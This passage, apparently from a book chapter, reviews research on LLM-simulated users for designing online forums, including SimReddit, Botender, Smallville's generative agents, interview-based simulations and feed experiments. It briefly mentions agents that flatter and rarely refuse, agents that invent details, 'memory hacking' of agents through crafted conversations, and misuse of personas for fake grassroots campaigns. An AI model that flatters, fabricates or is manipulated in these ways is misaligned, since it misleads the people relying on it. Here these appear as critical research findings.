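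But once the founder has asked for a troll, the number of trolls in the simulation is no longer evidence of how many the real forum will have. At the earlier rate of one troll per 500 people, a thousand members would include about two. If the founder makes one of the ten seed personas a troll, and GPT-3 keeps that proportion when it extends the list, the thousand members will include about a hundred, fifty times as many. The simulated threads are still useful for writing rules, but a founder who used them to decide how many moderators to recruit would recruit far too many.

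Later systems have the same property in a more elaborate form. In the system that Hong and colleagues built, each simulated user has one of nine roles, such as networker, lurker or bully, and probabilities for posting, commenting and sending messages. The number of hostile comments in such a system largely reflects its settings. Prompt wording can matter just as much. In COSMOS, the share of toxic content ranged from 0.03% to 27.43% depending on the wording.

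### Looking for the hard cases on purpose

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare problems, and a simulated troll tests only what the designer thought to request. Software can instead look for the weak points in a design and write a test for each. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) does this for bots, the automated accounts that welcome a community's newcomers, answer questions and warn people who break rules. It lets members of a server on Discord, a chat platform, write a bot's instructions together in ordinary language. Each instruction has a trigger for when the bot should act and an action for it to take.

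Before community members adopt a new instruction for their bot, Botender generates scenarios meant to make them argue about it. A language model first searches the instruction for a phrase that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to harm the community. "Inappropriate language" is ambiguous, for instance, and a list of banned words is too narrow because it catches innocent uses and misses related insults. Botender then writes a user message to expose the weakness, sends it to the bot and collects the reply. It also checks that the exchange demonstrates the problem. Members see five of the scenarios that pass this check and vote on whether the bot behaved well in them.

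In each scenario, only the user's message is invented. The bot's reply comes from the software that will later run on the server, so a bad reply is a real fault in the bot, and the only uncertainty is whether anyone will ever send that message. A language model writes every part of SimReddit's threads, so a bad thread is not direct evidence of a real fault.

Kuo and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that the SimReddit study lacked. They recruited 90 people with experience of online communities and gave each a bot's instruction with two sets of five scenarios, one from Botender and one of ordinary test cases generated for the same instruction. The participants didn't know which set was which. Most chose Botender's set as the one that revealed more ways to improve the instruction. The difference was smaller for single scenarios, where average agreement that a case revealed room for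 improvement was 3.5 for the ordinary cases and 4.1 for Botender's. One participant wrote that the bot's replies could make users "feel unimportant, unheard, and excluded", which is a problem for the community even when the bot follows its instructions.

Thirty-one members of six Discord servers then used Botender for five days. The servers ranged from a group of five friends to a student organisation with 429 members. Participants saved 800 test cases and put 69 bot tasks into use, including one that answered angry messages like an old cowboy calming his horse. When they changed an instruction, they were more often responding to the generated scenarios than to other prompts. Over 96% of participants wanted to keep the tool.

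This is better evidence than a laboratory session, because real communities lived with the bots. Still, participants received $100 each and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, so the high activity doesn't show what people would do unprompted. The study also had no comparison group that designed bots without the generated scenarios. Five days is too short to find out whether a bot puts off newcomers, as some well-meant anti-vandalism bots did on Wikipedia.

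### False confidence and other dangers

The most likely harm from a tool like SimReddit is false reassurance. A founder who adds a rule and then reads a hundred peaceful threads may decide that the forum can open without moderators. This mistake is easy to make because the output looks like a working community. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), which deals with simulations for public policy, blames part of the trouble on users who treat a simulation as a crystal ball. It recommends treating it as a workshop for discovering questions they hadn't thought to ask.

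Designers could consider adding a safeguard when a simulation produces a bad thread, without ever removing one just because a batch of simulated threads shows no problems. Too many rules can put newcomers off, however, so the founder should ask whether a problem seen once in a simulation justifies a permanent rule in the sidebar.

Simulations can also mislead designers by directing their attention. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 researchers practised their interviews on simulated people before meeting real ones. They found gaps in their plans and wrote better follow-up questions. They also saw that a cooperative simulated person can hide a weak question, that an unexpected detail is easy to dismiss because a machine produced it, and that themes suggested by the software can determine how a researcher interprets everything afterwards.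 A forum's designer can make the same mistakes. After reading forty threads about disguised adverts, the founder will probably be looking for adverts on the day the forum opens, and may be slow to notice other problems.

Realistic simulated abuse is unpleasant to read. Testing on simulated users spares real members, but it exposes designers to some of the abuse instead, since they may have to read hundreds of threads and deliberately ask for the worst ones. When the abuse targets a minority, it weighs most on designers who belong to that minority, and the team may need their judgement most. A team can reduce the harm by warning readers, hiding flagged threads until someone chooses to open them, and letting people decline the task without explaining why.

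The members of minorities in these threads are simulated too, and a designer may mistake their replies for the views of the real group. If a simulated target of harassment shrugs it off, that is almost no evidence that a real one would stay on the forum. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, or treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result. The argument concerns government policy, where the stakes are higher than on a hobby forum, but a forum's founder can meet the demand cheaply by paying a few people from the group to review the threads. These reviewers can also point out abuse that the model left out.

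Some of Park and colleagues' choices limit these dangers. Leaving race and gender out of the interface makes stereotyped members less likely, and presenting the threads only as possibilities warns designers against overconfidence. Neither choice stops someone from misusing the technique. A program that invents a thousand people with consistent interests and has them discuss a topic could also write the posts for a fake grassroots campaign, in which one organisation poses as a crowd of concerned citizens. The organisation would only have to copy the posts from the simulation to a real platform.

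It is debatable how much a design tool adds to this danger. Anyone with access to a current language model can already ask it for a thousand personas, and SimReddit doesn't help with the harder part of a fake campaign, which is getting the accounts past a platform's defences. SimReddit's operators can still make misuse less convenient by logging what people generate, limiting bulk downloads and marking every page as simulated.

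## How simulated users are given memory and plans

Members of SimReddit remember nothing once a thread ends, so a quarrel in one thread can't affect how they treat each other in the next. Suppose Dave, a member of the home-repair forum, gives a beginner dangerous advice about wiring in March, then insults Rosa, an electrician, when she corrects him. When Dave posts again in April, Rosa will probably remember him, and so will some of the people who watched the quarrel. They may check his answers more carefully or stop helping him. SimReddit can't reproduce these reactions.

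Separate simulated threads also can't show how a forum's customs change slowly, no matter how many a designer reads, because such changes depend on what the same people have read and written before. For example, regulars who answer a question about dripping taps kindly the first ten times may answer the fortieth with "use the search box", and newcomers who see this learn that curt replies are normal.

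*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to store a simulated user's whole history and show the model only the memories that matter at the moment. The paper calls a simulated user of this kind a generative agent. When the researchers instead gave the model a summary of everything and asked a simulated café worker, Isabella, what she was passionate about, she gave a bland answer about collaborations and cleanliness. Another option is to put each member's whole history into the prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts, but they can still overlook one quarrel among hundreds of posts about taps.

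### Storing and choosing memories

Six researchers, five of whom had worked on SimReddit, built a small simulated town called Smallville in the style of the game The Sims. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, controlled its 25 inhabitants. Each inhabitant starts with a paragraph about their job, family and acquaintances. The software splits this paragraph into separate statements and stores them as the inhabitant's first memories.

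From then on, the software adds a line of plain English for each thing the agent does or sees nearby, such as "The refrigerator is empty". It also records when it created the line and when the agent last used it. This growing list is called the memory stream. Before an agent acts, the software scores all its memories and copies the highest-scoring ones into the prompt, as many as fit. The formula is

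score = *a* × recency + *b* × importance + *c* × relevance

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights, all of which the researchers set to 1.

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of game hours since the agent last used the memory, so it halves in just under six game days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the software stores the memory. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8. For relevance, the software converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and measures how closely the two lists match (the cosine of the angle between them). It then rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

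Suppose Rosa sees a new post from Dave and has only three memories. The scores below use invented values for importance and relevance. Each arrow points from the original value to the rescaled one.

| Rosa's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave insulted her, 240 hours ago | 0.30 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.8 → 1 | 2.00 |
| Dave thanked her for a tip, 48 hours ago | 0.79 → 0.70 | 4 → 0.33 | 0.6 → 0.67 | 1.70 |
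| She posted a photo of a shelf, 2 hours ago | 0.99 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, it includes the insult, and Rosa answers Dave with that in mind. If the researcher sets the weight on importance to zero, the insult's score drops to 1.00 and the score for Dave's recent thanks drops to 1.37, so the prompt includes the thanks instead. The researcher's choice of weight can therefore determine whether Rosa bears a grudge.

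The formula also helps grudges last. Recency is measured from the last time a memory was recalled, so each time Rosa recalls the insult, its recency returns to the maximum and she becomes more likely to recall it again. Real grudges may well work like this, but Park and colleagues chose the three ingredients because they worked well together in the town, and didn't fit them to data on human memory.

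### Drawing conclusions and making plans

Simulated users need more than a list of events to form a view of someone's reputation, because a reputation is a conclusion drawn from several events. When the researchers asked Klaus, a simulated student who had only such a list, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he named the dormitory neighbour he passed most often, though they had never had a real conversation. With an added step called reflection, which draws conclusions from remembered events, he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

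Reflection begins when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which takes about 50 events if they average three points each. In Smallville this happened two or three times a day. The model reads the agent's latest 100 memories and proposes three questions those memories could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The software retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, citing the supporting memories. The conclusions join the memory stream and can support later ones. On the forum, Rosa could conclude from several of Dave's bad answers that he is careless about safety, and she might then distrust his plumbing advice too.

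Agents also need plans, because a model that decides each moment separately can make individually sensible choices that are absurd in combination. When prompted repeatedly for what an agent named Klaus should do now, the model had him eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00. In the full design, the model first outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. As the day goes on, the software repeatedly prompts the model to decide whether the agent should react to what it has just seen. If so, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. If the reaction is to talk to someone, the model writes each speaker's lines using that speaker's memories of the other.

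A simulated forum member needs much less planning than a townsperson. Dave's plan might cover when he logs in and which repair he is working on, but it can leave out offline routines such as meals.

### Two days in Smallville

The researchers ran the town for two days of game time and tracked how two pieces of news spread. At the start, only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café, and only Sam knew he was running for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. They checked each agent's claim to know the news by finding the conversation in which the agent had heard it.

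Isabella spent the day before the party inviting people and decorating. Five of the 12 invited agents came. Of the seven who didn't come, three had other commitments, including a painter busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but made no plan to go.

The agents also got to know one another quickly. Of the 300 possible pairs, the share who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222. The agents made up only six of their 453 answers about acquaintances.

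The researchers had supplied Isabella's wish to hold a party and Maria's crush on Klaus, whom Maria then invited. The rest came from the agents' conversations, which is a real advance on SimReddit. But this was a single run with no real town for comparison, so nobody can say whether 13 agents hearing about the party is unrealistically many. If 13 simulated users heard about a rule under one design and eight under another, a designer shouldn't read much into the difference, because two pieces of news in the same town differed by that much.

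### Does each part help?

Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of the two days to test whether memory, reflection and planning all contribute. The questions covered who the agents were, what they remembered, what they planned, how they would react to events such as a burning breakfast, and what they thought of the people they had met. Agents with the full design answered each question, and so did agents running three versions with parts removed. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the agent's life also answered in character. A hundred other people then ranked the answers by believability.

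The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system developed for video games, in which a higher rating means more wins.

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without any stored memories, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

If the researchers kept TrueSkill's standard settings, the full design would beat the version without reflection about 69% of the time, and the version without any stored memories, which is much like a SimReddit persona, about 93% of the time. Reflection helped when a question required combining several experiences. Without it, an agent named Maria couldn't say what Wolfgang would like for his birthday, though she had talked to him many times. With reflection, she suggested something related to composing music with mathematics.

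*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes from this work that agents without retrieval and reflection lose coherence within hours of simulated time. That may be true, but the interviews don't show it, because the researchers never ran the town with the reduced versions. Every version answered from the same two days of memories, which came from a run of the full design. The interviews also measured only whether answers were believable, and an answer can be believable even if no real person in that position would give it.

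### What the errors would do on a forum

Some of the agents' mistakes came from failing to retrieve a memory. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but wasn't sure there was a party. On a simulated forum, a member who broke a rule after a warning might be defiant, or the software might have failed to retrieve the warning. Because the memories are stored in plain English, the designer can check whether the warning was in the prompt.

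Other agents embellished what they knew. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the 18th-century economist. If an agent says something like this in conversation, the listener can store it and pass it on. A designer studying how rumours spread would then have to separate the rumours the design encourages from those the model generates.

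The most troublesome error for a platform test is excessive politeness, which the researchers suspect comes from training the model to follow instructions. Mei ended conversations with her husband by saying it was good talking to him as always. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no. Over time she took on their interests, and when asked about English literature, she said she was very interested in it. On a simulated forum, the same drift would look like members settling on shared customs, and the designer might wrongly credit the forum's rules. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), which also uses generative agents, warns that long simulations may make behaviour more uniform and that the memory system works less well over long periods.

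Park and colleagues suggest populating simulated forums with generative agents so that designers can study interactions that develop over time, though they didn't build such a forum. They warn that agents should never replace real people in studies or design work. They recommend them for early prototypes, when participants are hard to gather, or for tests that would be risky with real people. One untested risk is memory hacking, their term for using a carefully written conversation to convince an agent that something happened when it didn't.

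### A thousand real people

The inhabitants of Smallville are fictional, so nobody can check their behavior against that of real counterparts. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated real people instead. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

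To simulate a participant, the software puts the interview transcript in the prompt and asks the model to answer as that person. There is no town and no stream of new experiences. The researchers then count how often the simulation picks the same answer as the person on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. They removed questions that were too close to those in the interview. The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and the researchers have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, which gave these results:

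| Method | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 2024 version became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, not the share of answers the simulations got right. The same division gives 87% for the new interview simulations, but always choosing the most common answer already gets 75%.

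Simulations based on a paragraph that participants had written about their background and personality did hardly better than a method that ignores the individual. This is the most discouraging result for designers who write personas. SimReddit's personas are even shorter, at only a phrase each.

Interviews are expensive, with each participant receiving $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. But when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, preserving about three-quarters of the improvement over demographics. A founder might therefore get useful material from much shorter interviews with likely members, although a random fifth of a long interview covers more topics than its first 24 minutes.

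### Why a crowd is harder than a survey

The money games are a little more like a forum than a survey is, because the result depends on what other players do. In one game, players decide how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on demographics were off from people's actual choices by 0.27 on average. Simulations based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29, so the extra information didn't help. Predicting the same average choice for every person gave an error of 0.28, and when people played again, their own choices differed by 0.21.

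The five experiments resemble design tests because each compares how people respond to different conditions. Even the best simulations typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold. Effects that were larger in people tended to be larger in the simulations too, which is encouraging for a designer who only wants to rank alternatives, but five experiments are too few to rely on.

A forum adds another difficulty, because small errors about individuals can become large errors about the group. Imagine 100 members are watching an argument. One will attack without any encouragement, another will join after one person has attacked, another after two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up attacking. Now suppose the member who would have joined after one attack waits for two instead. Nobody follows the first attacker. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this argument about riots in 1978. A simulation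 could be right about 99 of the 100 members and still predict that all of them will attack when only one would on the real forum.

Park and colleagues warn that accuracy for individuals doesn't guarantee accuracy for a population. Li and Tao argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) that realistic agents wouldn't be enough even if researchers had them. A group's behavior also depends on who sees which messages, when each person can act, and what the rules reward or punish. The interview study doesn't measure the effects of these factors, because every participant saw the same questions.

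### From the laboratory to a company

Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, who worked on both the town and the interview study, have since founded the company Simile. It grew out of a question about social platforms, according to the newsletter Turing Post, but now does mostly market research. In *The Simulation Company*, Simile describes its product as "the first AI simulation of society, populated by agents based on real humans". It also advertises the product as a way to validate design choices, and is building a model meant to predict human behaviour in any situation.

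Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* that investors put $200 million into the company in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after it raised $100 million. In autumn 2025, CVS Health used 400,000 simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims accuracy of 85% to 99%, but Dina notes that these are the company's own figures and that critics dispute the whole idea.

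Before relying on such a figure, a customer should ask what it measures and what score always guessing the most common answer would have earned. A platform designer should also ask whether anyone has tested how the simulated people treat one another. That can't be determined for Simile from the interview study. The company doesn't use the study's data, which Stanford holds for academic research only.

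### What memory costs

With memory, a designer can follow the same members for weeks and see whether someone returns from a ban angrier, whether regulars lose patience with beginners, or how far word of a new rule spreads. Simulating members with memory takes far more computation than generating separate threads. Simulating two days for the 25 agents in Smallville cost thousands of dollars and took several days. If the total was $2,000, that is $40 per agent per day, and at that rate a forum of 1,000 members would cost $1.2 million to simulate for a month.

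Models of that quality have become much cheaper, and forum members make fewer decisions than townspeople, so the bill would be far lower, but it still grows quickly. If 1,000 members each read 30 posts a day and the software stores every post as a memory, the model must rate the importance of 30,000 memories a day before anyone writes a reply. The designer also has to pay for several runs. Barolo points out that researchers must choose between larger models, whose costs rise sharply at the scale of a whole platform, and smaller ones tuned for the task.

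Li and Tao warn that the format of memories, or the point at which the software cuts them off, can determine a simulation's results without anyone noticing. They also criticise simulations in which everyone knows a piece of information as soon as it exists. If the founder of the repair forum writes a new rule into every simulated member's starting memories, the simulation can't show how many people would have missed the announcement.

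Suppose the founder wants to know whether a one-week ban calms a quarrel. With Smallville's settings, an unused memory's recency score falls to 43% of its original value in a week. The other members also collect newer memories during the ban, so when the banned member returns, they may be friendly simply because the quarrel is no longer in their prompts. The founder can repeat the test with the score falling by 0.1% an hour instead of 0.5%, so that it is still at 85% after a week. If the ban then stops working, the earlier result depended on the forgetting rate, and the founder still doesn't know whether a one-week ban would help.

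## What happens when a feed and a follower network are added

In Smallville, agents noticed whoever was nearby, and in SimReddit chance determined whether anyone replied. On most large platforms, software picks a few posts to show each person, based on whom that person follows and what others have liked or reposted. Adding such a feed creates a feedback loop in which reposts bring an author new readers, some of whom become followers and can repost the author's next post.

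Suppose the home-repair forum gets a follow button and a repost button, and Rosa and Dave each start with 20 followers. Each follower reposts one in twenty of Rosa's careful answers, but one in ten of Dave's rants about overpriced electricians. Every repost reaches 20 new people, and one in twenty of them follows the author. Rosa's following then grows by 5% with each post and Dave's by 10%. After 30 posts, Rosa has about 86 followers and Dave about 350. People are only twice as likely to repost Dave, but he ends up with four times the audience. (These are invented numbers, and real audiences overlap, which would slow both of them down.)

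No single thread would show the founder this, so the simulation has to let the network grow.

### Two earlier simulations

Facebook worked on simulating users before language models could play them convincingly. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, describe WW, a scaled-down Facebook whose users are all bots. The bots send friend requests and messages through the company's real code, which runs to hundreds of millions of lines. A separate layer of software keeps them away from real users. Engineers can also use this layer to change what the bots can see or do, for example to test a new privacy restriction without changing the platform's code.

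Some of the bots learn by trial and error. A scammer bot earns a reward for finding suitable targets, and the engineers look for restrictions that make this harder. Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish "platform realism", which WW has because it runs on the real code, from "end user realism", which it often doesn't need. The distinction makes sense for finding software faults, and they estimate that up to a quarter of Facebook's most serious bugs arose from users interacting with one another. But a bot trained to earn a reward would poorly predict which posts people would want to repost.

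Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, instead combined a very simple platform with users who could read. They based 500 personas on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and had GPT-3.5 play them. Simulated users shared news stories from July 1, 2020, then liked and commented on one another's posts. The simulation covered roughly one day.

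The researchers compared three feeds. The first showed the most popular posts from the 30 accounts each user followed, most of which were politically similar to the user. The second showed the most popular posts from anyone. The third, a "bridging" feed, ranked each post by its likes from the party opposed to the author's.

To measure contact between the parties, they used the E-I index, where E (external) counts interactions between members of different parties and I (internal) counts interactions within a party:

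E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

If two comments in ten cross party lines, the index is (2 − 8) / 10 = −0.6. It runs from −1, when nobody interacts with the other side, to 1, when everybody interacts only with the other side.

| Feed | Toxicity | E-I index, comments | E-I index, likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.97 |
| Popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
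| Bridging | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.18 |

Showing everyone's popular posts raised the share of comments that crossed party lines from about 6% to 15%, but made the conversation nearly 50% more toxic. Users responded to posts that upset them, and their responses made those posts more visible. With the bridging feed, two-thirds of comments crossed party lines, and toxicity was lower than with the other two feeds.

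The likes are weak evidence for bridging, because that feed promotes posts that already have likes from the other party. The low toxicity is more interesting, since tone isn't part of the ranking rule. But software scored the toxicity, and the results give one number per feed without showing how much runs differed. The follower network was also fixed in advance, so a popular post could reach more people, but its author couldn't gain followers.

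### A platform that grows its own network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) let simulated users choose whom to follow. They again took 500 personas from the election survey, and a language model added an occupation and detailed hobbies to each. GPT-4o mini simulated the users for 10,000 steps. At each step, the software picked one user at random, so each got about 20 turns in a run. That user could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something from their timeline or follow someone.

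A timeline has ten posts, five from accounts the user follows and five from strangers. Strangers' posts are more likely to appear if they have many reposts.

The researchers ran this baseline version five times and used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how unevenly attention was distributed. It is the average gap in follower counts between two randomly drawn users, divided by twice the average number of followers. For example, four users with 0, 0, 2 and 6 followers have an average of 2. There are 16 ways to draw two of them in order, counting draws of the same user twice, and the average gap is 2.5, so the Gini coefficient is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. If all four had 2 followers, it would be 0, and if one user out of 500 had every follower, it would be 0.998.

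They also measured the correlation between how extreme users' politics were and how many followers and reposts those users attracted. A correlation is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together along a perfect straight line.

| Run | E-I index of follows | Gini, followers | Gini, reposts | Correlation of extremity with followers | Correlation of extremity with reposts |
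|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.74 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.86 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.89 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 5 | −0.84 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Average | −0.84 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

An index of −0.84 means that only 8% of follows crossed party lines. This homophily, the tendency to connect with people like oneself, was strong enough that software could roughly recover the parties from who followed whom alone. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts.

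Chance would produce some of this inequality. The average user had 6.9 followers, and if every follow had gone to a random user, the follower Gini would be about 0.21. Random reposting would give a repost Gini of about 0.50, because there was only about one repost per post and a third of posts would get none. Follows and reposts were both far more unequal than this on the simulated platform, but the repost Gini of 0.94 is less extreme than it seems because the chance baseline is 0.50.

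More extreme users had slightly more followers. The correlation was 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower counts. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that this is weak, but interpret it as a "social media prism", the sociologist Chris Bail's term for the way platforms make politics look more extreme than it is.

### Six attempts to improve it

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six interventions that other researchers had proposed, running each five times. Four change which strangers' posts appear in the timeline, and the other two hide information.

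| Design | What changes | Followers of the most-followed user | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 203 | |
| Chronological order | Strangers' posts appear newest first | 56 | Much less inequality, but a stronger link between extremity and influence |
| Downplaying popular posts | Posts with few reposts get priority | 132 | Somewhat less inequality |
| Boosting the other side | Posts from political opponents get priority | 188 | Little change |
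| Bridging | Posts that score well for empathy and reasoning get priority | 168 | Slightly more follows across parties, a weaker link between extremity and influence, slightly more inequality |
| Hidden counts | Users don't see follower or repost numbers | 190 | More following and reposting, otherwise little change |
| Hidden biographies | Users don't see a biography when deciding whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

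Chronological order had the largest effect, cutting the follower Gini from 0.83 to 0.51 and the repost Gini from 0.94 to 0.73. Popularity no longer gave a post extra exposure, which broke the loop at that point. Users spread their follows more widely, but the average user still had 6.9 followers and follows stayed as partisan as before.

An odd side effect of chronological order was that extremity correlated more strongly with influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background. Reduced luck could also explain the stronger correlation. In the baseline, a few users became hugely popular, often by luck, which obscured the effect of everything else. With less luck involved, any real difference between users shows up more clearly in a correlation, even if it brings them fewer followers.

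The correlation between extremity and follower count can rise even as extreme users' follower advantage shrinks. Suppose the correlation doubles from 0.11 to 0.22 while the standard deviation of follower counts falls from 20 to 7 (every figure except the 0.11 is invented). A user whose extremity is one standard deviation above average would go from having about 2.2 extra followers to about 1.5. A designer worried about extremists should therefore check how many followers they have as well as the correlation.

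Unlike the 2023 bridging feed, the one in this study uses software called Perspective API to score each post for qualities such as empathy and reasoning, regardless of who liked it. The feed moved the E-I index from −0.84 to −0.74, raising the share of follows that crossed party lines from 8% to 13%. However, it also concentrated visibility on a narrow set of high-scoring posts. The increase in inequality was small, and the most-followed user had fewer followers than in the baseline.

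This result is very different from that of the earlier bridging feed, where two-thirds of comments crossed party lines. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier feed controlled the whole timeline and this one controls half. People also comment on posts by opponents they would never follow.

Hiding the counts made simulated users less selective. They reposted in 58.6% of steps instead of 52.5%. They also followed more people, though still mostly from their own party, and the average user ended up with 8.4 followers. In the reasons the model generated for its choices, users often cited follower counts as a sign of influence.

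### What five runs can show

Some of these results are more reliable than others. The Gini coefficient of follower counts stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 in all five baseline runs, so chance can't plausibly explain a drop to 0.51.

The case for bridging is much weaker. Run 1 of the baseline, which had no intervention, also scored −0.74. In the same run, the link between extremity and followers nearly vanished, which is the other improvement Larooij and Törnberg credit to bridging. So in one of five runs, the unmodified platform did roughly what the bridging feed did on average.

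The average difference is still informative despite one unusual run. If the bridging runs varied as much as the baseline ones, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in the E-I index is 0.01 to 0.18. But with six interventions, chance alone would produce a gap this large for at least one of them about 15% of the time. Bridging may well help a little in this simulation, but five runs are too few to be sure.

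Running each condition 30 times would cut the uncertainty by more than half. A later study of a simulated echo chamber, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), did this, but with only 100 users and 15 rounds, whereas each of Larooij and Törnberg's runs took several hours.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may be "rooted in the very architecture of social media platforms", in networks that grow through emotional sharing. They argue this mainly because the problems appeared on a platform that offered only posting, reposting and following, "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". If they are right, changing the feed would be only a technical tweak, and a designer would have to rethink how posts and followers work.

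That description doesn't fit their baseline, because the software filled half of every timeline with strangers' posts, favouring those with many reposts. This is a crude recommendation algorithm that ranks by engagement. The researchers' own chronological intervention consists of removing it.

The chronological runs are therefore the better test. Removing the ranking eliminated about half of the follower inequality beyond what chance would produce, so the algorithm caused a good part of it. Homophily did not fall, so it evidently doesn't depend on engagement ranking in this simulation.

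Larooij and Törnberg also treat the effects they observed as upper limits, because they made each intervention more extreme than a commercial platform would tolerate. This is doubtful for the four feed changes, since they reordered only five of the ten posts and a real platform could reorder all ten. They did not change the architecture itself, so their finding that six other changes didn't solve the problems is only indirect evidence about the cause. A direct test would remove the repost button, or replace followers with topic groups, and see whether the problems went away.

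The homophily could also come from the language model. *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs* had models play 50 people with random locations, hobbies and favourite colours, and each chose up to five others to connect with. They preferred people like themselves on every attribute, and a shared favourite colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby. Even a shared lucky number had some effect. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, simulated users also moved towards others with similar opinions over time, and described their own camp more favourably. Models with these preferences would probably connect Democrats with Democrats whatever the platform's design.

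Larooij and Törnberg repeated the baseline with two other models, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, and found the same broad patterns, so the result isn't specific to GPT-4o mini. But several models can share a bias, and the preference for similar people in the network experiment appeared in every model tested.

The paper is also more careful than some of the coverage. Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, wrote that platforms "may be doomed" to polarisation, whereas the paper presents its findings as a starting point for further research. Its authors have separately written a review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. In an interview quoted by Tangermann, Törnberg said that using AI isn't a "perfect solution", because of its biases and limitations.

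### Segregation without a feed or followers

Törnberg has since made part of the argument without language models. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) uses an agent-based model in which 2,000 users, each with one of two fixed opinions, are randomly assigned to 20 communities. Users repeatedly look at ten random members of their community. If too few agree with them, they move to another community without knowing who is in it.

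Users who leave only when at most one of the ten agrees with them are tolerant, since they stay even when eight disagree. In an evenly split community, such a user has an 11 in 1,024 chance, or about 1%, of leaving at each check. But a few departures can make the split uneven. At 70:30, a member of the minority has a 15% chance of leaving at each check, while a member of the majority has a chance of about 1 in 7,000. The minority keeps shrinking, and most communities end up almost entirely one-sided.

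This supports the claim that segregation can arise without any algorithm. It also makes followers and reposts harder to blame, because this model has neither. So the founder of the repair forum couldn't count on avoiding segregation by organising members into groups.

Törnberg then added a filter that made some of the ten members agree with the user. Communities became more mixed, because fewer people felt outnumbered and left. By the same reasoning, a feed that pushes opponents' posts at people could make them leave. The 2025 simulation couldn't have shown this, because its users kept taking turns however unpleasant their timelines became.

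The result depends on the assumption that outnumbered people leave. Törnberg checked this against comments on r/MensRights, a subreddit that grew more uniform between 2008 and 2015. Among members whose language was closest to the community's average, 13.5% stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 20% of those furthest from it. This fits the assumption, but he notes that unusual language can reflect a different topic or style as well as disagreement.

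### What happened on real feeds

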